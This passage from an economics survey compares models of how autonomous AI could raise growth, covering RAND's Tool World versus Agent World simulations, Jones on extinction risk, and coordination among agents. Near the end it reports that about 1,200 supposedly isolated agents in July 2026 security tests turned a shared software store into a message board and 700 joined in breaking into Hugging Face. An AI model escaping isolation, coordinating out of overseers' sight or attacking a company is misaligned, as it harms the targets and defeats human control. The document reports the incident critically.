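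Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each of three feedback loops would be enough on its own to sustain accelerating AI progress. The odds are about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for the production of more chips. The chip production loop, which has the highest odds, relies mainly on accumulation, as in the 8.2 percent example, and needs AI that can help build and run factories as well as write programs.

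Research effort could also work differently when AI supplies it. Trammell and Korinek point out that a firm can build larger AI systems as well as more of them, while it can expand human research only by adding more people. More effort might then bring better returns than it has in the past. But researchers may have to run experiments one after another, or wait for data that only the wider economy can produce. In either case, adding more AI researchers would soon contribute little.

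Even if the feedback eventually dies out, research could speed up greatly for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The total computing power of those chips had been doubling every ten months, a 64-fold increase in five years.

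*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* also derives a threshold for AI's share of research effort. With the baseline numbers in its proofs, growth explodes once AI contributes about 93 percent. But those numbers imply a return to research of one, while Bloom's estimate is one third. With Bloom's estimate, the threshold would be 278 percent, so no amount of AI research could produce an explosion. The proofs also contain mistakes. For example, one result is supposed to show that the threshold is higher when AI and human researchers depend on each other, but the formula gives a lower threshold when the dependence is moderate.

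### How much autonomy each result needs

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at least one, research can produce explosive growth even if AI works alone on only some of the economy's tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that when the elasticity is below one, the tasks humans still do eventually slow growth. The thresholds in these models refer to work that AI does without oversight.

Permanent growth is harder to achieve from investment alone, because such investment-driven growth eventually stops if people must always do a fixed share of tasks and the elasticity is below one. A high degree of autonomy can still produce the same growth for some time. As long as AI workers are scarce, people do some of the tasks that AI could do, so each new AI worker adds as much as another person would. Trammell and Korinek show that the economy then behaves as if AI could do everything. If AI can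 do a share b of tasks, this lasts until there are b / (1 − b) AI workers for every person.

The table applies this rule to the 8.2 percent example, starting from an economy with no AI workers. New investment goes into AI workers until there is just enough machinery for them.

| Share of tasks AI can do alone | AI workers per person when human tasks start to limit output | Years until then | Output compared with the start |
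|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 9 | 8 | 4 times |
| 95% | 19 | 15 | 7 times |
| 99% | 99 | 35 | 36 times |

For the first five years, an economy where AI can do 80 percent of tasks grows exactly as fast as one where it can do all of them. After that, growth depends on how easily other work can replace human work, and on whether AI takes over more tasks. Growth would stay at 8.2 percent a year only if the share of tasks that need people halved about every nine years.

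How people oversee AI therefore matters more than whether they are involved at all. If every AI worker needs a fixed amount of human time, investment cannot raise the number of AI workers per person beyond a certain point. But if people only audit samples, as the tax firm can for steady, routine work, investment can keep increasing AI labour.

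## RAND's comparison of assistive and autonomous AI to 2045

In a study for RAND, Sytsma estimates how much income a country would give up by restricting AI to assistance. Sytsma simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045, using mostly US data, under two scenarios. In Tool World, AI can only help people. In Agent World, AI can do any job without supervision, and firms can run as many agents as they can pay for.

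On average, output grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World and is 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few extreme simulations raise the 3.6 average. In a typical simulation, output is only about 1.7 times as large.

### Two versions of the same economy

The two worlds have different production functions:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × M))^(1−α)

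Here L is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of workers one agent can replace. Capital's share, α, is 0.35. Both worlds start with the same capital, population and technology.

If Agent World has one agent for every ten people, and each agent does the work of ten people, the labour supply doubles. In Tool World, labour grows only as fast as the population, at a rate that falls from 0.7 percent a year to 0.5 percent by 2045.

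Sytsma lets ω range from 1 to 10. An agent at 10 works around the clock, or about four times human hours, and gets more than twice as much done per hour as a human. The range excludes agents that are less productive than an average worker, although Sytsma acknowledges that current systems may fall below that level.

In the Tool World equation, AI directly helps only researchers, whose discoveries then raise A. A support worker with AI suggestions therefore answers no more queries in the model than one without them, whereas Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a gain of 15 percent. This is one reason why tools raise output in 2045 by only 3 percent. If tools made every worker 15 percent more productive, output would eventually rise by about 15 percent even without any effect on research.

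### How compute becomes agents

The number of agents depends on the stock of compute, C:

M = χ × C,

where χ is the number of agents that one unit of compute can support. Each year the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on new compute, and 15 percent of the old stock wears out. The price of compute falls by 15 percent a year, so the same money buys 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. Sytsma stops the price from falling below 1 percent of its 2025 level, but it would not get there until about 2053.

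In the simulations, an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days of computation. A petaFLOP-day is the computation a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second. Sytsma assumes that the human brain works at that speed, so a full-time working year takes about 87 petaFLOP-days. The agents that need the least computation therefore seem to be about as efficient as the brain, while those that need the most use 1,000 times as much.

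A "takeoff" then makes agents more numerous. From a year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents per unit of compute rises as compute gets cheaper. Sytsma suggests the formula

χ = starting χ × (price of compute in 2025 / price now)^η,

with η between 0.1 and 1. At the top of that range, each unit of compute supports 26 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025. Since the same money also buys 26 times as much compute, it pays for about 670 times as many agents. At the bottom of the range, it pays for 36 times as many.

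Sytsma calls this self-replication, but the number of agents does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. The formula depends on a price that falls on a fixed schedule, whatever the agents do. Agents do add to their own numbers indirectly, because they raise output and the economy spends a share of it on more compute.

The table shows the ranges for the AI parameters and Sytsma's own grades for the evidence behind them.

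| Parameter | Range | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP spent on new compute | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Extra research output from giving a researcher AI tools | 10% to 90% | Weakly grounded |
| Workers that one agent can replace (ω) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Human researchers that one agent can replace | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of compute (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
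| Year of takeoff | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Strength of self-replication (η) | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
| Effect of AI researchers on how fast ideas get harder to find | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Every number that differs between Agent World and Tool World, except spending on compute, is in the bottom two grades. Even for compute spending, only the lower end of the range is close to current levels, and the upper end would be a wartime level of effort. The simulations can therefore show what follows from the ranges, but not how likely any outcome is.

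### How fast ideas get harder to find

Agents also do research in Agent World. As printed, the equation for new ideas is

yearly increase in A = λ × R^β × A^φ,

where R is research effort, β is 1 and φ is 0.45. In this form, a larger stock of knowledge makes new ideas easier to find. But Sytsma describes a positive φ as making them harder to find, and says that φ = 0 gives Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. Both descriptions fit a different equation:

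growth rate of A = λ × R / A^0.45.

This is the usual idea production function, and probably the one Sytsma meant. The error matters little by itself, because dividing the printed equation by A gives a growth rate of λ × R / A^0.55, which behaves almost the same way.

The value of 0.45 matters more. Sytsma attributes it to the 2020 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the paper behind Bloom's estimate of the return to research. The 2017 version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the exponent at 3.4 for the whole US economy and 0.2 for computer chips. New ideas are therefore almost as easy to find in Sytsma's simulated economy as in the chip industry.

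If agents raise research effort tenfold and it stays there, annual growth in technology jumps from 0.9 to 9 percent. By the time technology has doubled, growth is still 6.6 percent with Sytsma's exponent, but it has fallen below the original 0.9 percent with Bloom's.

Without AI, the choice of exponent makes little difference. Over 20 years, technology growth would rise from 0.9 percent to about 1.3 percent with Sytsma's value and fall to about 0.8 percent with Bloom's. A model can therefore match the recent past well and still greatly overestimate what a surge in research would achieve.

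### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random combination of parameters.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, compared with Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Growth of 4.6 percent for 20 years multiplies output by 2.46, and growth of 2.0 percent multiplies it by 1.49. At the median growth rates, Agent World therefore ends up 1.65 times as rich. Even at the average growth rates, it ends up only 2.1 times as rich.

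The average gap in output is so much larger because compounding makes the largest gaps far larger than the rest. If nine of ten economies became 1.7 times as rich and the tenth became 20 times as rich, the average would be about 3.5, which is not close to the result for any of them. In some of Sytsma's 1,000 simulations, Agent World's output is several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. A single simulation with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average ratio.

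A 65 percent gain in 20 years would still be very large. It is about 20 times the gain from tools in the same model, though this comparison understates the benefit of tools because, in the model, they do nothing for ordinary workers.

The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of compute can support (χ), though spending on compute and the agents' skill at research also matter a lot. The typical result depends partly on how a modeller distributes the random draws. When χ is drawn evenly between 0.00001 and 0.01, nine in ten draws fall within a factor of ten of the maximum, where agents need the least compute, compared with only a third when χ is drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale.

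In about 2 percent of simulations, Tool World grew faster, by 0.1 percentage points a year on average. Sytsma explains that agents in these runs were inefficient and short of compute. That should not be enough to put Agent World behind, since it could use its AI as tools instead. But in the equations, human researchers in Agent World get no help from AI tools:

Tool World: research effort = human researchers × (1 + boost from tools)

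Agent World: research effort = human researchers + AI researchers × their relative productivity

If Agent World has very few agents, it therefore produces less research than Tool World. These runs probably reflect the missing boost and are not evidence that restricting AI can raise growth.

### Does growth jump when agents do 90 percent of research?

Sytsma also groups the simulations by the share of researchers who are AI agents. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when that share is below a quarter, but much faster by 2045 when it is 90 percent or more. Sytsma concludes that using some agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits, while a complete transformation leads to a different kind of growth.

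The size of the gap in growth around 2045 is unclear. Sytsma puts it at over 15 percentage points in the introduction, 25 or more in the summary and over 30 in the results. These figures are not comparable with the 3.8-point average, which covers the whole period.

Part of the jump comes from measuring agents as a share of all researchers, human and AI. Raising that share from 10 to 50 percent takes less than one more agent per human researcher, while going from 50 to 90 percent takes eight more. Above 90 percent, the number of agents per human has no upper limit. The last column of the table shows how much output would rise if the ratio of agents to humans were the same in all work, each agent did the work of one person, and machinery and technology did not change.

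| AI share of researchers | Agents per human researcher | Output compared with no agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.07 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 89 |

Output in this column appears to rise sharply at around 90 percent, even though the production function behind it has no threshold and each additional agent adds slightly less than the one before.

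The assumed fall in compute prices also contributes to the top group's fast growth. Once agents do nearly all the work, a country that spends the same amount on compute every year gets about 20 percent more agents a year if self-replication is weak and 38 percent more if it is strong. This increase alone raises output by 12 to 24 percent a year.

Sytsma offers a different explanation, that AI researchers become numerous enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But by 2045, total factor productivity in the top group is growing only 1.4 times as fast as it did initially. If the initial rate is the 0.9 percent to which Sytsma fits the model, it reaches only 1.3 percent, and nearly all the extra growth must come from the number of agents. The initial rate may be higher, since technology in this group also quadruples, which takes average growth of about 7 percent a year. Productivity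 growth would then be about 10 percent by 2045, still far too low to explain a gap of 25 or 30 percentage points.

The groups also don't show what would happen if a country raised its share of AI researchers, because the share is a result of the random draws. Simulations with cheap and plentiful agents have both many AI researchers and fast growth. A country with expensive agents would not get the same growth by requiring that they make up 90 percent of its researchers. To test the share's effect on growth, a modeller would have to change only the share of research that agents are allowed to do and keep all other parameters fixed.

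### What safety would have to be worth

None of Sytsma's simulations includes a disaster. Instead, Sytsma calculates how valuable the safety of Tool World would have to be to make up for its lower output. The calculation adds up output from 2025 to 2045, discounting future output by 8 percent a year. It then finds the increase in Tool World's total that would make a government indifferent between the two worlds. (The printed formula has the ratio upside down, but the results fit this description.)

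A government that is not very averse to risk would need an increase of 23 percent, worth 2.8 times GDP in 2025. A very risk-averse one would need 10 percent, or 1.2 times GDP, because it gives less weight to the simulations with very high growth. These figures are small compared with a 3.6-fold gap because most of the gain comes late, and at a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar of output in 2045 is worth only 21 cents in 2025. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

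The method also slightly overstates the benefits of Agent World because it counts all output as a benefit, including the up to 10 percent of GDP that goes into compute rather than consumption.

Comparing these amounts with the danger requires putting a monetary value on risks to life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, slightly more than a year's GDP per person. By that measure, it is worth giving up Sytsma's range of 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP to avoid a risk of death of roughly 1 to 3 percent for everybody. The relevant risk here is the part that autonomy adds, rather than the total danger from advanced AI, which many people who worry about it put higher than that.

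Sytsma also estimates the value of bringing the takeoff forward by a year. The median is 0.6 times GDP, or about 5 percent of GDP per month, and 90 percent of simulations fall between 0.2 and 3.8 times GDP. Part of this value comes from ordinary growth, because the formula moves the whole path of output forward by a year. It would give nearly 0.2 times GDP even for an economy without AI.

Sytsma infers from these numbers that safety measures causing a delay of more than about 24 months would cost more than 1.2 times GDP, the lowest estimate of what Tool World's safety would have to be worth. But a delay of any length can be worthwhile if it makes AI safe enough. At Jones's price, a one-year delay that costs 0.6 times GDP is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.6 percentage points.

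### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the danger into the model itself. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. People should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth from AI / yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, which makes the left-hand side about 6. The right-hand side is 10, so some use of the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side is only 5 and people should not use the AI at all.

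How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 percent.

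In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. The Agent World column applies Jones's formula to Sytsma's median growth rate of 4.6 percent, assuming that this rate lasts forever and that consumption per person grows as fast as GDP. The alternative in every case is growth of 2 percent, which is also the rate in Tool World.

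| Risk aversion | Agent World, 4.6% growth | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 15% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, a society should therefore reject Agent World if autonomy adds more than about 3 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Even infinite consumption would not justify a risk above 7.1 percent. This is because, if a year of life at current US consumption has a value of 6, infinite consumption raises that value only to 7, and ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway.

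Longer lives would justify taking far more risk with AI than higher incomes would. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, a risk of more than 25 percent could be worth taking. A model like Sytsma's measures only GDP, so it leaves out both this benefit and the danger.

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people consider extinction much worse, and counting it that way would lower all the limits in the table. The formula also uses one coefficient for both how people value extra income over time and how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of formula, warns that the first may not show the second.

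A government can also spend money to reduce the risk. In most of the scenarios in his later paper, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), and in some scenarios the best amount is over 20 percent of GDP. Spending 1 percent would use only a small part of the gains in a typical Agent World simulation, although most of those gains would come years after the spending.

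### What the assumptions contribute

Sytsma assumes that people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Agents in the model therefore do no damage, and nobody has to check their work.

The median result would change little if people had to oversee the agents. To make an economy 1.65 times as rich without better technology or more machinery, agents would have to supply about 1.2 workers' worth of labour per person. If overseeing one worker's worth took a tenth of a person's time, people would spend about 12 percent of their time on it, and most of the gain would remain. But at that rate nobody could oversee more than ten agents, so the outcomes simulated with hundreds or thousands of agents per person would be impossible. A need for oversight would therefore lower the average gain much more than the median.

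The assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for people has a similar effect. If the elasticity of substitution were one half and people kept 5 percent of tasks, the 20-fold and 400-fold ceilings would barely change the typical simulation but would rule out the most extreme ones. If people kept half of all tasks and could not switch tasks, agents would have to increase the work done on the other half almost fivefold to reach the typical gain.

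*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a follow-up study of rivalry between two economies, keeps both assumptions and states that its findings depend on them. Unlike the 2025 study, it considers the possibility that a country that restricts AI has rivals that don't. In some simulations, the lagging country catches up because technology spreads. In others, the leader reinvests its gains and the gap keeps widening, even if AI does not speed up its own development. In those cases, a country that chose tools would lose more than the 2025 estimates suggest, and the longer it waited to change course, the less the change would help.

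## Why autonomous AI might still raise growth only gradually

RAND's study compares two extremes, but Korinek and colleagues vary autonomy by degree, as one of several settings in a model of the US economy up to 2030. Raising autonomy alone increases output, but most of the increase comes from the extra machinery that firms buy.

### Changing autonomy alone

Besides AI's reach, its adoption and the saving per use, the model has settings for the share of uses that AI carries out by itself and for how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI takes over. Separate settings control how easily displaced workers find new jobs. If firms could get all the capital they wanted at today's price, the gain would be roughly

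rise in output per worker = u × (a + ψ × (1 − ρ − a/2)),

where u is the share of people's work done with AI, a is the saving per use on a logarithmic scale, ψ is the share that AI carries out by itself and ρ is the number of new tasks per automated task.

The saving, a, counts equally whether AI helps a worker or replaces her. Autonomy adds a further gain because a worker whose task AI takes over can do other work, while firms buy machines to do the old task. New tasks for people reduce this further gain by shifting some production back from machines to workers. The a/2 appears because automated work gets cheaper and so takes a smaller share of spending.

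Capital becomes more expensive when firms want more of it, and the model's exact equations account for this. The table shows the results of these equations for the middle scenario when only ψ changes. The calculations assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, and they leave out AI's effect on research.

| Share of AI use that is autonomous | GDP compared with no AI | Capital stock | Average wage | Labour's share of income |
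|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.6% | +4% | +4.1% | 59.7% |
| 50% | +7.4% | +11% | +2.6% | 57.3% |
| 75% (the scenario's own value) | +8.9% | +14% | +1.7% | 56.1% |
| 100% | +10.3% | +18% | +0.8% | 54.8% |

Full autonomy more than doubles the gain in GDP, but total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent in every row. The rest of the gain requires investment. Going from no autonomy to full autonomy takes additional capital worth about half a year's GDP, and replacing the part that wears out each year would use up about two fifths of the extra output. Workers as a group do worse as autonomy rises, because more of the same productivity gain goes to the owners of capital.

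This exercise probably understates the effect of autonomy, because it holds both the saving per use and the amount of use fixed. If dropping human checks raised the average cost saving from 36 to 55 percent, the gain in total factor productivity would rise from about 3 to about 5 percent. In the model, that larger saving counts as a change in productivity rather than autonomy.

The autonomy setting is also only a rough measure of how much human time the work still takes. For a survey of US adults, Korinek and colleagues counted "AI does most of it, with workers checking" as half automated, whether the checking takes two minutes or an hour.

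### Three scenarios for 2030

The paper's three scenarios change autonomy together with everything else.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving per use | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that is autonomous | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
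| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Autonomy explains little of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios. If AI in the modest scenario were as autonomous as in the extreme one, and nothing else changed, the GDP gain would rise only from 1.6 to about 2.1 percent. The gain would stay small because people would still rarely use AI, and it would save little when they did.

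Autonomy matters more when AI is powerful and widespread. In the extreme scenario, where autonomy is 90 percent, GDP would be about 43 percent higher than without AI once every displaced worker had found a new job. With autonomy at 50 percent, it would be about 33 percent higher. Because workers change occupations slowly, however, GDP in the extreme scenario is only 32 percent higher in 2030, and almost 18 percent of workers from cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are unemployed. The more work AI takes over at once, the longer the economy needs to re-employ the displaced workers.

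Even if growth reaches 15 percent a year, AI in this model permanently raises only the level of GDP, not its growth rate. AI can take over only cognitive work, which employs about 62 percent of workers. If it did all of that work at no cost and capital were unlimited, GDP would end up about seven times as high as without AI. At the growth rate of the extreme scenario, the economy would reach that level in less than 13 years, and growth would then return to its old rate. Faster progress in robotics would raise this limit, but the paper leaves it out, which is the main reason the scenarios end in 2030.

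The smooth rise in output is as much an assumption of the model as a result. Anton Korinek and colleagues chose S-shaped curves for AI's reach and use, and in their model new discoveries never make further automation easier. They therefore regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the papers in which AI research produces explosive growth, so the difference comes from what each model includes. Several reviewers told Anthropic that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

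### Paying for the machines

Since autonomous work shifts production from people to capital, the results depend on how quickly an economy can add capital. The model represents this with an elasticity. At its standard value of 3, a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
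|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario, the gain in GDP is twice as large with unlimited capital as with an elasticity of 1. Wages depend on capital even more. When capital is scarce, AI takes over people's tasks without enough new equipment for the work that remains, and the average wage falls below what it would have been without AI.

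The standard value of 3 looks optimistic for such a short period. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than without AI. Capital is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 firms would have to invest nearly two years' worth of GDP on top of ordinary investment, or more than half of GDP every year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but defend it by pointing out that firms can build computing centres in a year or two and raise the money worldwide.

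Even so, the United States probably could not borrow that much from the rest of the world within four years, especially if other countries were building computing centres too. Falling chip prices would reduce the amount needed, but the model, which has only one kind of capital, leaves them out. An AI as capable and autonomous as the one in the extreme scenario might therefore take considerably longer to raise GDP by a third.

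### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They still consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. They agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they think this would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held, and that fully autonomous AI would not guarantee any of them.

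Autonomous AI might raise growth only gradually if automation doesn't spread quickly across the whole economy. An agent that can do all of an accountant's work without supervision wouldn't automate construction, and it wouldn't raise productivity in accounting until firms adopted it. In the model's extreme scenario for 2030, people use AI for three fifths of the suitable work, and it raises total factor productivity by about 13 percent. If they used equally capable, productive and autonomous AI for only a fifth of that work, the gain would be about 4 percent. Autonomy could speed up adoption by removing the need for trained supervisors, but firms would still have to reorganise their work and decide who is liable for mistakes.

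Autonomous AI might raise growth only gradually if the share of spending on the goods that firms automate falls, which is the demand side of the weak-link problem. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If half of spending goes to goods whose output grows by 30 percent a year and half to goods whose output grows by 1 percent, the economy grows by 15.5 percent. If the share spent on the fast-growing goods falls to a tenth, the economy grows by only 3.9 percent with the same technology.

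Better AI would eventually handle many messy jobs that are hard to automate today, but it would not create more land or minerals. It also could not supply goods that people value because a person provides them, such as a ballet, even if a robot could dance it perfectly. When Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, asked what would stay scarce in an economy with advanced AI, Imas named this "relational sector", in which human involvement is part of what the customer pays for. The case for slow growth depends heavily on a guess about how much people would spend on such things in a much richer economy.

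**Growth could be slow if there are too few buyers for the output or firms are unwilling to invest.** A million additional human workers would spend their wages on food and housing, whereas a million AI agents need only electricity and hardware. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Owners of capital tend to be richer and to spend a smaller share of their income. Their savings can pay for new machines, which keeps demand up as long as firms expect to sell what those machines will make. More autonomy shifts more income away from workers, which makes firms less likely to expect those sales. Governments could offset the effect on demand with taxes and transfers, and central banks could do so by lowering interest rates.

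**AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy economic value.** Agents that can run a company's systems without supervision can also attack them that way, so autonomy increases this danger as well as the benefits. If attacks destroyed 5 percent of output every year, GDP would be 5 percent lower but would grow at the same rate as before. To hold growth down for a decade, attacks would have to destroy a growing share of output, or frighten firms into keeping people in charge of work that AI could do alone.

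AI would have to be autonomous to cause explosive technological progress by automating research, but autonomy would not be enough, because AI systems doing research would still need computers, laboratories and test results.

The claim that all five assumptions must hold is too strong. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth exceeds 15 percent even though the stock of ideas grows by only 2.02 percent a year, compared with 1.67 percent without AI. Rapid automation can therefore produce double-digit growth for several years without an explosion in research. The claim is still partly defensible, because AI may need to help improve itself before it can save as much per task as the scenario assumes. Anthropic considers this likely.

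Moll and Imas have also bet that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a loose test of their argument because they would win it even if growth reached 12 percent, which would prove them wrong about double-digit growth.

### How well agents work together

An agent may need no supervision on its own task and still depend on people to divide up a larger job, pass on information and combine the results. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, therefore distinguish an agent's competence at individual tasks from its coordination, meaning how well it works with others. They model firms made up of people, AI agents or both. Their illustrative formula is

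output per worker = L × e^(1.75 × m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1),

where L is the firm's competence, m is the number of workers and y is their average coordination. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the net effect of working with more colleagues. When y is below 1, misunderstandings and divided attention outweigh the help that colleagues give each other, and output per worker peaks at a size of

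best size = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1.

Doubling competence doubles everyone's output but doesn't change the best firm size. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile, and once y exceeds 1, a bigger firm is always more productive. The table applies the formula with L set to 1.

| Coordination (y) | Best number of workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
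| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.05 | No limit | 8.1 with 1,000 workers, 11.5 with a million |

Imas and colleagues call AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human at every task but its coordination is no higher than 1. They call it "supercooperative" if its coordination is above 1 but it does not beat every human at every task. Artificial superintelligence beats every human at every task and has coordination above 1.

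The paper's example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders and writers are each excellent at one skill and poor at the other. Because the weaker skill holds a firm back, a specialist of either kind working alone has a competence of only 1.8, while a balanced team has a competence of 5. A team can therefore outperform an AI that is more competent than any team member working alone. When AI with roughly average human abilities enters this economy, all 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 because AI drives down the price of what they make. In a note on the paper, Imas expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

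If AI becomes supercompetent, AI firms in the example still work best with about seven agents. If it becomes supercooperative and demand is large enough, a single giant AI firm takes over the market. Imas and colleagues call this a phase transition. Production shifts suddenly to that firm, but total output does not necessarily jump. Just above the threshold, with y at 1.05, making a firm ten times larger raises output per agent by only 12 percent. The model has no investment or research, so it cannot show whether the growth rate would change.

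Jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly. In one version of the example, AI slowly becomes more competent, and a firm that employs both people and AI reduces its specialists from 4.58 to none. In another, AI becomes better at coordinating, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when coordination reaches about 0.85, because firms run entirely by AI can then undercut firms of people. The loss is sudden partly because the example assumes that every specialist is equally productive and accepts the same minimum pay, so the same fall in AI's costs makes all of them too expensive. With a more varied workforce, the losses would be spread over time.

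There is plenty of evidence that agents still coordinate poorly, but it quickly becomes outdated. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together rather than to single agents working for longer.

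During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper presents this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not do their assigned work, but organising a joint attack by 700 agents takes some skill at coordination. The larger failure was that the agents did something nobody wanted, which gives firms a reason to keep people in charge even when agents can work together.

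If coordination is the bottleneck, economic growth may lag well behind AI test scores, because most tests measure one agent at a time. Growth could then speed up even if individual agents don't obviously improve. Coordination problems are therefore a better explanation for slow growth now than a reason to expect it to continue.

### The case for building AI that works with people

Unger and Narayanan want people to steer AI while it works. They accept that automation is sometimes the right choice, but they think trying to automate all human labour is unpromising for both technical and economic reasons. They also describe several problems that developers of collaborative AI would have to solve.

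One approach is to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. For example, a coding agent writes source code that an engineer can read and change. If it had learned to produce only machine code, engineers could accept or reject its work but could hardly improve it. Agents in law or medicine are closer to producing only a final result, because few public records show how lawyers and doctors get from a problem to a result. Companies are now collecting such records, though mostly to automate the work.

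Slow responses are another problem. People cannot have a conversation with an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question, so they hand over the whole task and check it later. Many programmers say that supervising agents this way leaves them overloaded and unable to concentrate. Unger and Narayanan suggest that faster agents, which people could redirect at any moment, would restore programmers' concentration and might even improve it.

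Whether collaboration produces more than delegation depends on how much the person's steering improves the result. The tax firm's reviewer can check 40 finished returns a day. If she instead worked alongside an agent for the 24 minutes it takes to prepare each return, she would complete 20. After an ordinary check, 1 percent of returns still contain an error, which costs the firm an average of $5 across all returns. Even if her steering removed every error, the firm would save $5 per return but complete half as many. Collaboration is therefore a poor choice for routine work, but it is far more promising for a merger contract or a research project, where a good decision halfway through can be worth more than several additional finished documents.

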